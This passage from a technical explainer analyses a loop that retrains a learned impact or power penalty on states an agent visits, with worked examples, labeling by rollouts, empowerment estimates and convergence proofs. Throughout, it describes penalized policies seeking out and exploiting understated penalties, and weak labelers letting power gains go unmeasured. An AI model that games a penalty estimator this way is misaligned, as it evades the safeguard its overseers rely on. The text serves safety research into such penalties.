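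The designer can keep labels from earlier rounds because attainable utility depends only on the world and the auxiliary reward. The value of a room with a broken vase is the same in round ten as in round one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, old labels often go out of date because the value function predicts what the current policy will earn, and that changes with the policy. Attainable utility labels become unreliable only if the environment changes or if the method used to obtain them has since improved, in which case the designer should recompute them.

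Keeping all the data means that training takes more compute each round, and the old data can outweigh the new. If the initial dataset has a million pairs and a round adds 10,000, the new pairs make up about 1% of the total. A network that minimizes its average error could then fit the old data well and remain wrong about the states that the policy now visits. To avoid this second problem, Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari predictor on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. The designer can also give new pairs more weight or drop part of the initial dataset. Ross and colleagues also note that early policies make many mistakes and may visit states that stop mattering as the policy improves. They let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, although the version without this help often performed best.

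Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these options for language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and found that keeping all the data worked best.

### A new policy or the old one

After retraining the estimator, the designer can continue training the existing policy or train a new one from scratch. Both Atari loops continued the same policy, which takes less compute. In SafeLife, training against the penalty took 3.9 million steps, so ten rounds with a restart each time would take 39 million.

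The old policy may be unable to adapt. By the end of a round, it may almost always choose the action that the estimator overrated, so when the correction lowers that action's score, the policy needs to explore again to find something better. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and for the robots they adjusted a bonus for random behavior because their algorithm might otherwise have explored too little. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was the most robust choice for language models.

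Restarting gives a cleaner test of the estimator, since the new policy's behavior doesn't depend on what the old one learned. The new policy can also find errors that the old one would have missed, as the new agents did in Ibarz and colleagues' frozen test. But the designer has to repeat the whole training schedule, including the gradual increase in λ that keeps a new policy from settling on doing nothing.

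In either case, if the designer chose λ while the estimator understated penalties, the corrected penalties will be larger, and the same λ may stop the agent from doing its task. In reward learning, the scale of the predicted reward is arbitrary, and Ibarz and colleagues rescaled it every 100,000 steps to keep training stable. Rescaling an impact penalty, however, changes how much it weighs against the task, which is the same as changing λ. The designer may therefore have to choose λ again after a large correction.

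If the learning algorithm reuses stored experience, the designer should also store each step without its penalty and compute the penalty from the current estimator whenever the algorithm learns from that step. Otherwise the policy would keep learning from penalties that the designer has already corrected. Ibarz and colleagues' agent did the equivalent with its reward, keeping observations and actions in memory and computing the reward from the current predictor whenever it learned from them.

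### A worked example with four routes

In this simplified example, an agent chooses among four routes, each treated as a single action, and λ = 1. We assume that relabeling gives the exact penalty for the route the agent took and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The designer keeps all past labels and trains each policy until it picks the route with the highest estimated score.

| Route | Task reward | True penalty | True score | Initial estimated penalty | Estimated score, round 1 | Estimated score, round 2 | Estimated score, round 3 |
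|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chosen | | | | | A | B | D |

In round 1 the policy takes route A, which appears to score 9. Relabeling reveals a penalty of 8 instead of the estimated 1, so A's true score is 2. In round 2 the policy takes B, which appears to score 8, and relabeling lowers that to 2 as well. In round 3 the policy takes D, which has the highest remaining estimate, 6. Relabeling confirms D's penalty of 0, and the loop stops.

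With a frozen estimator, the policy would have stayed on A, with a true score of 2. The loop raises the true score to 6, but the best route is C, with a true score of 7. The policy never tries C because C's estimated score never rises above 3.

The policy benefits from an error only in the first two rounds. When it takes a route whose penalty is understated, it produces the label that corrects the error. Under the assumptions above, the policy can therefore benefit in at most as many rounds as there are routes with understated penalties, which is two here.

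If the estimator were a neural network, correcting its estimate for one route would also change its estimates for others. This can help. If correcting the estimate for A also raised the estimated penalty of B to 6, perhaps because both routes pass fragile objects, B would appear to score only 3, and the policy would move to D in round 2. But retraining could also lower a correct estimate, which would give the policy a new error to exploit, and some loops of this kind never converge.

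### Which errors remain

The loop corrects a penalty that is too low, because the policy takes the underpenalized action and the designer relabels it. But if the penalty is too high, the policy avoids the action and the designer gets no data to correct the estimate. The policy would try route C only if its estimated penalty fell below 2, and nothing in the loop lowers it from 5.

The same reasoning limits how much the agent can lose by stopping too early. At a stable point, the chosen route's estimated score is correct and at least as high as any other route's. If an untried route is truly better, its penalty must therefore be overstated by at least the difference in true scores. For example, route C is better than D by 1, and C's penalty is overstated by 4. The loss cannot exceed the largest overstatement among the untried routes.

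The estimator is likely to overstate an impact penalty often, since errors can only raise the estimate for a harmless action. Over the rounds, the loop corrects the understated penalties that the policy finds but leaves most of the overstated ones, so the agent will probably end up more cautious than the true penalty requires.

The stable point in the example is safe because route D has no impact, but reaching it depends on the estimator having been right about D. Suppose the initial estimated penalties had been 8, 8, 12 and 7, so that none was too low. The estimated scores would be 2, 1, −4 and −1. The policy would take A, relabeling would confirm its penalty of 8, and the loop would stop there, even though A has the largest true penalty. An estimator that overstates the penalty of every harmless option can therefore leave the agent on a harmful one.

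A weaker guarantee holds in general. The estimated penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the formula subtracts a value from itself. When the loop stops, the chosen action's true score is therefore at least the task reward for doing nothing. If doing nothing earns 0, the chosen action's true penalty, including λ, cannot exceed its task reward. The agent may still cause harm, but only as much as λ allows for that reward.

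The loop also has a drawback, because the agent really took routes A and B in rounds 1 and 2, with penalties of 8 and 7, before reaching the stable point. This does no damage in a simulator, but in the real world the estimator would learn about the vase only after the robot had broken it. Leike and colleagues make the same criticism of feedback on an agent's own behavior, which can respond only to outcomes that have already occurred. They want a reward model to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, so that it can lead the agent to good outcomes it has not tried and keep it away from bad ones. In this example, route C is the good outcome and routes A and B are the bad ones.

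They suggest asking users about hypothetical situations, possibly generated by a learned model of the environment, but warn that such a model may be poor at depicting states the agent has never reached. With an impact penalty, the designer can instead compute values for actions the agent did not take. If the four routes begin in the same state, relabeling all of them in round 1 would reveal C's true penalty immediately, and the policy would choose C in round 2. In a gridworld with five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards, this requires 150 fresh values per state instead of 60. Relabeling these actions does not help with a good route that begins several steps away from any state the policy visits.

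The designer could also encourage the policy to try new routes by reducing the estimated penalty of every untried route. With a reduction of 4, and no estimate allowed below zero, the initial estimated scores become 10, 9, 7 and 6. The policy tries A and B as before and then settles on C. But the reduction also makes harmful routes look better. Suppose there is a fifth route with a task reward of 9, a true penalty of 9 and an estimated penalty of 5. With the reduction, its estimated score is 8, so the policy takes it before reaching C and causes more harm than on any other route. Without the reduction, its estimated score is 4, and the policy never takes it.

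## Where would the true attainable utility come from?

Relabeling is the hardest step of the refitting loop. In reward learning, a person can choose between two clips because the clips show everything the choice depends on. But a person can't judge attainable utility by looking at a state, because computing it requires solving an optimization problem. Someone who sees a broken vase can tell that the robot has lost some options, but not whether the attainable utility for a randomly drawn auxiliary reward has fallen from 140 to 138 or to 90.

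The designer has to compute the labels, and can do so exactly in a small world with known rules. Elsewhere, the designer can continue Q-learning on the new states, or start a second policy from them and measure how much reward it collects. Both methods make errors, which the estimator then learns.

### Exact values in small worlds

The standard exact method is value iteration. It stores one number V(s) for every state and repeatedly applies

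V(s) ← maxₐ [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.996, so a table of zeros is wrong by at most 250. About 1,950 sweeps reduce that error to 0.1. With 50 states, five actions and 30 auxiliary rewards, this takes about 15 million small updates, which a laptop can do in seconds.

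Value iteration gives the true value of every state, including those that no policy has visited, so a designer who can run it does not need the refitting loop. Small worlds are still useful for testing the loop, because the designer can train an estimator on part of the world, run a few refitting rounds and compare the result with the exact values.

The method becomes impractical because each added movable object multiplies the number of states. A five-by-five grid with one agent and four numbered boxes has 6,375,600 arrangements, and a fifth box multiplies that by 20. The computation for relative reachability grows even faster, because every state is also a target to reach. Turner notes in his thesis that naively estimating all the reachability functions is quadratic in the number of states, which means about 41 trillion pairs for the four-box grid. For a fixed set of auxiliary rewards,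 the attainable utility table grows only in proportion to the number of states, but that is still too fast for a world like SafeLife.

### More Q-learning on the new states

The simplest way to extend the designer's earlier training is to add the new states to the data and continue Q-learning on the auxiliary Q-functions. But Q-learning bootstraps, so each new label relies on the network's own estimate for the next state. With γ = 0.996, that estimate can be as high as 250, while the observed reward is at most 1. Almost all of the label can therefore come from the network that the designer is trying to correct.

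In the laundry example, the faulty network predicted a value of 7 for the intact-vase reward after the collision, although the true value was 0. If it also predicts 7 for the next state, the new target is 0 + 0.996 × 7 ≈ 6.97, so one round of relabeling hardly changes the estimate. If the estimates for all later states fall at the same rate, a tenth of the error remains after about 575 rounds. Q-learning can reach the right value, but if the designer stops early, the labels will mostly repeat the old predictions.

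The new data may also lack the actions needed to estimate attainable utility. After breaking the vase, the laundry robot goes on to deliver the towels, so its trajectory contains no data on how clean the floor could get if an agent swept up the shards. Unless something explores from that state, Q-learning can value sweeping only by extrapolation. The designer therefore also needs data from a policy that pursues the auxiliary rewards from there.

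### Rollouts from saved states

A simulator allows a more direct measurement, because the designer can save a state and return to it. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the designer trains an auxiliary policy to collect as much of it as possible. Labeling a visited pair (s, a) then takes four steps:

1. Load state s, take action a, and let the auxiliary policy act for a fixed number of steps.
2. Add up the discounted auxiliary rewards from that rollout.
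3. Load s again, take the no-op instead, and do the same.
4. Repeat both branches several times and average the totals in each.

The two averages are the fresh values of Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op). Turner and colleagues' planning agent also compared two branches, but it took the value at the end of each branch from a learned table, so its penalty was only as accurate as that table.

Rollouts must be longer when the discount factor is closer to 1. With γ = 0.97, the steps after the 200th can contribute at most about 0.2% of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.996, they can contribute up to 45%, and covering 99% of the possible value takes about 1,150 steps. A designer can use a shorter rollout and add the estimator's prediction at the end, but then part of the label again comes from the network being corrected.

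Random variation between rollouts causes a subtler error. Suppose the total reward from a rollout has a standard deviation of 2 and the designer averages ten rollouts per branch. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so for a harmless action the absolute value of the measured difference averages about 0.7 instead of zero. Using the same random numbers in both branches removes much of this noise, because identical futures then give identical totals.

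### A weak labeler confirms the error

Even a perfectly measured rollout gives only a lower bound, because the auxiliary policy may be weaker than the best one. Let the labeler be the policy whose rollouts produce the labels, and let its shortfall be the amount by which it falls below the best policy. If the action truly increases attainable utility, then

measured gap = true gap − (shortfall after the action − shortfall after the no-op)

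An equal shortfall in both branches cancels out. The measurement goes wrong when the labeler is worse at using one situation than the other.

Suppose an action gives the agent control of a crane, and consider one auxiliary reward:

| | After the action | After the no-op | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attainable utility | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Collected by a labeler that cannot operate the crane | 5 | 4 | 1 |

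The labeler does as well as possible without the crane but collects only half of what it could with it, so the fresh label for the change is 1 instead of 6. If the action earns 3 more in task reward than waiting, and λ = 1, the penalized policy takes it because 3 − 1 is positive. With the correct label, the policy would wait, because 3 − 6 is negative.

If the old estimator also predicted a gap of 1, the new label matches its prediction and the stopping test passes. More rounds don't help, because they collect the same state and measure the same gap. If the old estimator correctly predicted a gap of 6, refitting replaces that with 1. The loop can therefore make the penalty worse, and the stable point it reaches reflects the labeler's limits.

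The same thing happens when an action destroys something. If the true values are 4 after the action and 10 after the no-op, a labeler that cannot operate the crane collects 4 and 5, so wrecking the crane appears to reduce attainable utility by 1 instead of 6. A weak labeler can also overstate a gap. If the true values are 10 and 8 but the labeler measures 9 and 3, a change of 2 looks like a change of 6. The agent is then too cautious, which is less dangerous. But optimization pushes the penalized policy toward understated gaps, and these are likely to be common in the states that the loop collects. Auxiliary policies from earlier rounds have never trained in those states, so they haven't learned to use whatever the penalized policy has found there.

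An experiment with language-model agents shows how much the labeler's ability can matter. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, modified a simulated shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in to reach the administration panel. GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without that memory it failed on all 20 attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. The experiment did not test labels, but it fairly clearly implies that the value of having the password on the screen, if estimated from GPT-4o-mini rollouts, would be almost zero, because that agent never logged in.

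Random behavior gives even weaker labels. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mention a 2020 method that approximates a person's empowerment by how much the final states vary when actions are random. Suppose an agent has found a note with the code to a four-digit lock. A random policy opens the lock once in 10,000 tries with or without the note, so the measured gain from finding it is zero.

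The auxiliary policies that produce the labels must therefore be able to use the power they are measuring. The designer has to train them further from the newly collected states before using them to label those states. To check the labels, the designer can train the policies longer and see whether the labels change. If the value after the action keeps rising while the value after the no-op stays the same, the earlier labels were too low.

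The designer can also score every rollout on all the auxiliary rewards. A policy trained for one reward may do better on a second reward than the policy trained for that second reward, and any policy's average return on a reward gives a valid lower bound on the attainable utility for that reward. Choosing the highest of 30 noisy averages would overstate the value, as maximizing over a noisy estimator does, so the designer should choose the policy with one set of rollouts and measure it with another.

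The ability of the best available labeler limits how much these measures help. If the penalized policy can use a resource that no auxiliary policy has learned to use, the labels will not reflect it. Trustworthy labels for a very capable agent require auxiliary policies that are about as capable and that deliberately use whatever power they find, which is acceptable only inside a simulator. Some states also allow no reset, so the second branch would be missing there.

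### What the labels cost

Suppose the designer relabels 1,000 visited pairs per round, with ten 200-step rollouts in each of the two branches. One auxiliary reward then takes 1,000 × 2 × 10 × 200 = 4 million simulator steps, and 30 rewards take 120 million, compared with about 5 million for a whole SafeLife run. With γ = 0.996 and 1,150-step rollouts, the totals are 23 million and 690 million. These figures cover one round and exclude further training of the auxiliary policies.

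The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer auxiliary rewards. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used a single learned one. With one reward, labeling would take about 4 million steps per round, roughly as many as training the policy. Another option is to share networks. Turner trained a separate value network for each auxiliary reward but notes that other researchers have built a single predictor that generalizes across both states and goals. In a deterministic world, one rollout per branch is enough, which cuts the computation by a factor of ten. Rollouts are also independent, so a designer with many processors can run them in parallel.

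Rollouts take far more compute when the labeler is a large language model, because it must generate text at every step. Song and colleagues needed about 24 hours on four A100 GPUs to generate 1,600 short gridworld trajectories with Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model they used. At the same speed and trajectory length, the 20,000 rollouts per auxiliary reward in the example above would take about 12 days.

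### Empowerment labels

A power penalty could use empowerment instead of attainable utility. This removes the need to choose auxiliary rewards, but computing the label still requires an optimization, because empowerment is the largest mutual information any policy could achieve.

If an agent stands in a room with four doors, each leading to a different place, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The mutual information between the door it takes and the place it reaches equals 2 bits only if it uses all four doors equally often. If it takes one door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.24 bits, although its options are the same. Garg and colleagues call the 2 bits potential or maximal empowerment and the 0.24 bits effective empowerment. Effective empowerment is a lower bound that depends on the agent's policy, and they warn that this bound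 can be very weak in practice.

An agent trained against a penalty on effective empowerment could reduce the penalty by behaving predictably, without giving up any options. The label would therefore have to be the maximum, which takes a lot of computation. Garg and colleagues note that one method that computes empowerment directly requires a finite set of actions, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the time horizon. With five actions and ten steps, there are 9,765,625 action sequences. According to Heitzig and Potham, the policy that maximizes the information is also harder to find than one that pursues a goal, because the optimization is non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

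EELMA, the estimator that Song and colleagues built for language-model agents, avoids the maximization and measures effective empowerment. It learns from recorded text trajectories. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and two scoring functions are trained to distinguish the future that followed a given moment from futures taken from other trajectories. One function uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. The difference between their scores approximates how much more likely the action made that future, and the average difference over many steps estimates the mutual information.

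The researchers compared EELMA with direct estimation, which counts how often each action led to each later state and computes the mutual information from those frequencies. They used a five-by-five gridworld with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which has only 81 configurations. Across states, the rank correlation between the two methods was between 0.80 and 0.94. They then had a language model paraphrase every observation, so that the same state appeared in many different wordings. The mean estimates, in bits, were:

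| Observations | Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Direct estimation | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Fixed format | EELMA | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Paraphrased | Direct estimation | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| Paraphrased | EELMA | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Counting breaks down under paraphrase because it treats each new wording as a new state. EELMA holds up in the gridworld, but in the Tower of Hanoi its estimate is about a twelfth of the true mean. Song and colleagues also report a root-mean-square error per state of only 0.127 bits for EELMA on the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi, against 0.438 for counting. This is hard to reconcile with the mean, which is off by 0.27 bits, because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average error over the same states. The two results must come from different runs or weight the states differently, so EELMA's accuracy under paraphrase is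 uncertain for the Tower of Hanoi.

Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the values directly, giving it statistics about the transitions from each state and a definition of empowerment. It overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25, whereas EELMA's errors were between 0.7% and 28%. Part of the overestimate probably comes from the scale, because they asked for scores from 0 to 10 and the true values were fractions of a bit. Such scores would need rescaling before they could serve as labels, and the test doesn't show whether the model ranked the states correctly.

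Even an accurate EELMA would be a weak labeler for a power penalty, because its results depend on the agent that produced the trajectories. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate in the gridworld fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, though the world had not changed. In a separate test, they computed the maximum empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agents' effective empowerment fell further below that maximum as boxes or disks were added, so the shortfall was largest in the more complex worlds, where a penalty would have to rely most on estimates.

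Effective empowerment can also overestimate power. In a simulated customer-service task where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid tool calls that produced varied error messages. A penalty based on these labels would count these mistakes as power.

### Exact values for metrics of human power

A designer may care less about the agent's power than about how much power it leaves to people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a measure for this. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability C to attain a goal is 1 in any state where the goal holds and 0 in a final state where it doesn't. In every other state, it is

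C(s) = γₕ × (the expected value of C in the next state)

where γₕ is a discount factor for the person. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of C² over all possible goals. Ignoring the discount, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, gives four goals with C = ½, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the power is 0 bits. Squaring rewards reliable control.

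In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, backward induction computes these values exactly. It starts with the final states, where C is known, and works back through the states that lead to them. It visits each state once, while value iteration needed about 1,950 sweeps. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give the same kind of procedure for an earlier version of the metric.

This capability involves no maximization, since the person's actions come from a given model of human behavior. Rollouts of that model therefore give an unbiased estimate of C rather than a lower bound. But if the model makes people out to be better at using their options than they are, the estimate will overstate their power, and more simulation won't reveal the error. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behavior.

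Using these values as labels creates two further problems. First, squaring a noisy estimate biases it upward. If the true capability is 0.1 and the designer averages ten rollouts that each either succeed or fail, the squared estimate averages 0.019 instead of 0.01. Multiplying the averages of two separate batches avoids this. Second, C depends on what the AI system does, because its actions can help or hinder the person. Unlike labels of attainable utility, these labels therefore go out of date when the system's policy changes, and the designer would have to recompute them in every refitting round.

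The 2025 paper proposes learning the power values in worlds too large for backward induction. The system first learns the model of human behavior, then learns the values together with its own policy. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less certain about the second. They tested a tabular version of the method in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their 2026 paper leaves scalable algorithms to a follow-up. It notes that the recursive definition should make approximation from samples possible, but it does not report an estimator that could serve as a labeler in a large environment.

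## Under what conditions does the loop provably settle?

The refitting loop provably settles if the labels are exact, the estimator stores a separate value for every state-action pair, and the designer keeps every label. The proof works by counting pairs, and its bound is far too large to be useful outside small worlds. Other proofs don't require separate values, but assume a limit on either how much the estimator can get wrong after fitting the old labels or how strongly the policy can react to a change in the estimator. None of these proofs gives a useful guarantee for a neural-network estimator combined with a policy that always picks the highest score.

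### Counting the pairs

The loop must end if the designer relabels every state-action pair the policy visits and the estimator reproduces all the labels collected so far. If every visited pair already has a label, the new labels match the estimator's values, so the stopping test passes and the loop ends. Otherwise, at least one pair gets its first label. Each pair can get its first label only once, so the loop takes at most one round per pair, plus a last round that confirms the result. No-op pairs don't count because their penalty is always zero. A world with 50 states and four other actions therefore allows at most 200 rounds before the last one.

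The argument makes no assumption about how the policy trains. The policy can restart or continue training, change its behavior completely between rounds, and exploit errors as well as any optimizer. It still exploits each error only once, as in the earlier four-route example.

The convergence theorem for attainable utility preservation requires infinitely many visits to every pair. This argument needs only one visit to a pair because the labels are exact. But its conclusion is weaker, since the estimator ends up correct only on the pairs that some penalized policy has visited.

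In the worst case, the loop needs all the rounds that the bound allows. If 200 routes all appear to have no penalty and each one's true penalty exceeds its task reward, the policy tries them one after another before it stops taking any of them. Usually a policy visits many new pairs per round, so the loop ends much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. In the five-by-five grid with four boxes, the bound is about 25.5 million rounds.

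Randomness weakens the stopping test, because the policy may not reach a rare pair in a given round. The limit on the number of rounds that add a new pair still holds, but a round that adds none no longer proves that the policy cannot reach any new pairs.

### Estimators that generalize

An estimator that generalizes can need far fewer rounds. Suppose the change in each attainable utility is exactly a weighted sum of 20 known features of the state and action, and the estimator has to learn the weights. Once the estimator fits the labels for some set of state-action pairs, it is also correct on every pair whose features are a linear combination of theirs. If it is wrong on a newly visited pair, that pair's features must be linearly independent of those already fitted. With 20 features, this can happen in at most 20 rounds, however many states the world has.

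The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, extends this count to other kinds of function. It depends on a tolerance and on the class of functions that the estimator could represent. A new input is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ by more than the tolerance on the new one. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which each input is independent of those before it. For a table, it is at most the number of entries. For weighted sums of features, it grows in proportion to the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

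If the true function belongs to the class and the refitted estimator fits all past labels, the two agree on every past pair. A visited pair where the estimator is wrong by more than the tolerance must then be independent of the earlier pairs, so the number of rounds with such errors is at most the eluder dimension.

The definition applies to neural networks but may be of little use for them. A unit of a network can output zero everywhere except in one small region of its inputs, and labels from other regions then give no information about that region. The number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the eluder dimension grows with it. The bound also assumes that some setting of the estimator matches the truth exactly, which a designer can rarely check.

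### The fewest rounds that could be enough

These bounds are upper limits on the number of rounds. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how few rounds could be enough to find a nearly optimal policy. They define a deployment as one run of a fixed policy, which may collect a large batch of episodes. They study environments with episodes of H steps, where rewards and transitions are linear in d features.

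In the worst case, a method that deploys one deterministic policy at a time needs on the order of d × H deployments, because each deployment explores only a few of the roughly d × H independent directions. If the method can deploy any policy, including a random mixture of many, the minimum falls to about H / log_d(N × H), where N is the number of episodes per deployment. With d = 10, H = 100 and a million episodes per deployment, the minimums are about 1,000 and 12 deployments, before constant factors.

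The limits depend on H because an agent that doesn't know how to get through the early steps can't collect data about the later ones, so each deployment extends the known region by only a few steps. Huang and colleagues give the example of Breakout, an Atari game in which a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. They also give algorithms that explore one layer of steps at a time and match both limits, up to a logarithmic factor for mixed policies.

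The lower bounds only partly apply to refitting. The loop can stop early at a mediocre policy, whereas Huang and colleagues require a nearly optimal one. They also note that starting states spread over the whole world could reduce the number of deployments, so a simulator that can load any state may avoid the problem too. But the difference between 1,000 and 12 suggests an easy improvement. A fully trained penalized policy is close to deterministic, so a designer who collects states from a mixture of policies, such as one that includes earlier checkpoints, might need fewer rounds.

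### A good round without settling

A loop might produce a good estimator even if it never settles. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved this kind of guarantee for DAgger, their method for imitation learning. They treat training as a repeated game. In each round the learner chooses a predictor before seeing the states it will be judged on, and its loss is the predictor's average error on those states. The learner's regret is its average error over all rounds minus the average error of the best single predictor, chosen with hindsight.

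DAgger retrains on all the data so far, so it always picks the predictor that would have done best in the past. If each round's loss is bounded and strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola, the average regret after N rounds is at most proportional to (1 + ln N)/N. That factor is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.056 after 100. Since the best round is at least as good as the average, some predictor in the sequence does nearly as well on the states it leads to as the best predictor does on all the data.

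The same reasoning seems to carry over to the refitting loop, with the estimator as the predictor and the penalized policy choosing the states. The regret bound holds even if an opponent picks the states, so it still applies when the policy seeks out the estimator's errors. The designer would have to keep every estimator and policy, measure each estimator's error on its own policy's states, and use the pair with the lowest error.

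However, the guarantee covers only average error. Suppose an estimator is exactly right on 999 steps of an episode but predicts a penalty of 0.5 instead of 4.5 on the step that breaks the vase. Its mean squared error is only 0.016. The guarantee is also relative to the best single predictor, so it means little if that predictor is poor, and it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

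### When the data respond to the predictor

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data on which they will next train. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. They then analyze repeated risk minimization, in which each model trains on the data that the last one produced:

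θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on a data point z. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. In the refitting loop, θ is the estimator, z is a visited pair with its fresh value, and the policy trained against θ determines D(θ). The update describes a refitting round that uses only the latest data, and a performatively stable model corresponds to a stable point.

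Whether the process converges depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. (In this part of the theory γ is not the discount factor.) A large γ means that the loss has a sharp minimum, which small changes in the data cannot move far.
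- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point change by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Each unit of change in the model shifts the data by at most ε, and each unit of change in the data shifts the model that minimizes the loss by at most β/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor is below 1 and the models converge to a single stable point at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. A factor of 0.5 reduces the distance a thousandfold in ten rounds, while a factor of 0.9 takes 66 rounds to do the same.

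If any of the conditions is missing, the process can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a smooth loss that has no curvature, where the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. In another of their examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the prediction reaches ½. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

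The loop also provably converges if designers take only one small gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, under a stricter limit on ε. With finite samples, the models settle only within a distance δ of the stable point, and the sufficient sample size grows as (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving δ multiplies that sample size by about 1,000.

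### Labels that stay put

In the bank's case, the prediction changes whether the applicant defaults. An impact penalty is easier in this respect, because the true attainable utility of a state in a fixed environment doesn't depend on the estimator. Only the visited states change between rounds. If the estimator can represent the true values exactly, those values have zero error on any set of states, so they are a stable point no matter how strongly the policy reacts to the estimator. If one round's data fully determined the estimator, the loop would reach that point after one retraining.

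Unvisited states are one reason the loss is not strongly convex. Data from the visited states don't determine the values elsewhere, so many estimators fit equally well, and the loop depends on which one the training happens to produce. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic term to the loss to make it strongly convex. For an impact penalty, however, this term would determine what the estimator predicts in unvisited states. If it pulled all predicted values toward zero, the values for the action and the no-op would become similar, and the estimated penalty would be small where the designer has no data.

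The estimator may also be too simple to fit all the labels at once. The best fit is then a compromise that depends on how often the policy visits each pair, so the estimator changes with the policy even though the labels stay the same.

By contrast, the labels for Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power change with the system's policy, so a refitted estimator would have to follow changes in both the labels and the states the policy reaches.

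Whether the framework fits the loop depends on how the designer trains the policy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic theory has no memory, because the environment responds to each model as though it were the first. This matches a loop in which the designer trains a new policy from scratch in every round. If the policy instead continues training from the previous round, the states it visits also depend on earlier estimators.

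Performative prediction also has a stronger goal than stability. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error of all possible models when each is tested on the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a designer can check stability by testing one model on its own data, but must compare all models to check optimality. Optimality in this sense is the wrong goal for an impact penalty. An estimator that assigned an enormous penalty to every action except the no-op would be performatively optimal, because the agent would stay still and the estimator's prediction of zero would be perfectly accurate, but the agent would be useless.

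### How sharply the policy reacts

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action has no finite sensitivity. If two routes have estimated scores of 3.00 and 2.99, raising the estimated penalty of the better one by 0.02 shifts every visit to the other route. The convergence theorem therefore can't apply, for the same reason it fails in the example with the jumping outcome.

A softmax policy reacts gradually. It chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose there are two routes with task rewards R₁ and R₂ and estimated penalties p₁ and p₂, before multiplication by λ. The difference in score is

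x = (R₁ − λp₁) − (R₂ − λp₂)

and the policy takes the first route with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)). The slope of q with respect to x is q(1 − q)/τ. The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is ½, where it equals ¼, so the slope is at most 1/(4τ). Changing p₁ by one unit changes x by λ. The probability of the first route therefore changes by at most

λ/(4τ)

for each unit of change in an estimated penalty. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 1.25, so an increase of 0.1 in one estimated penalty can shift up to 12.5% of the visits to the other route.

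The policy's sensitivity grows in proportion to the penalty weight λ, so doubling λ requires doubling the temperature to keep the same bound. But a higher temperature also makes the agent act more randomly, including when the alternatives are harmful.

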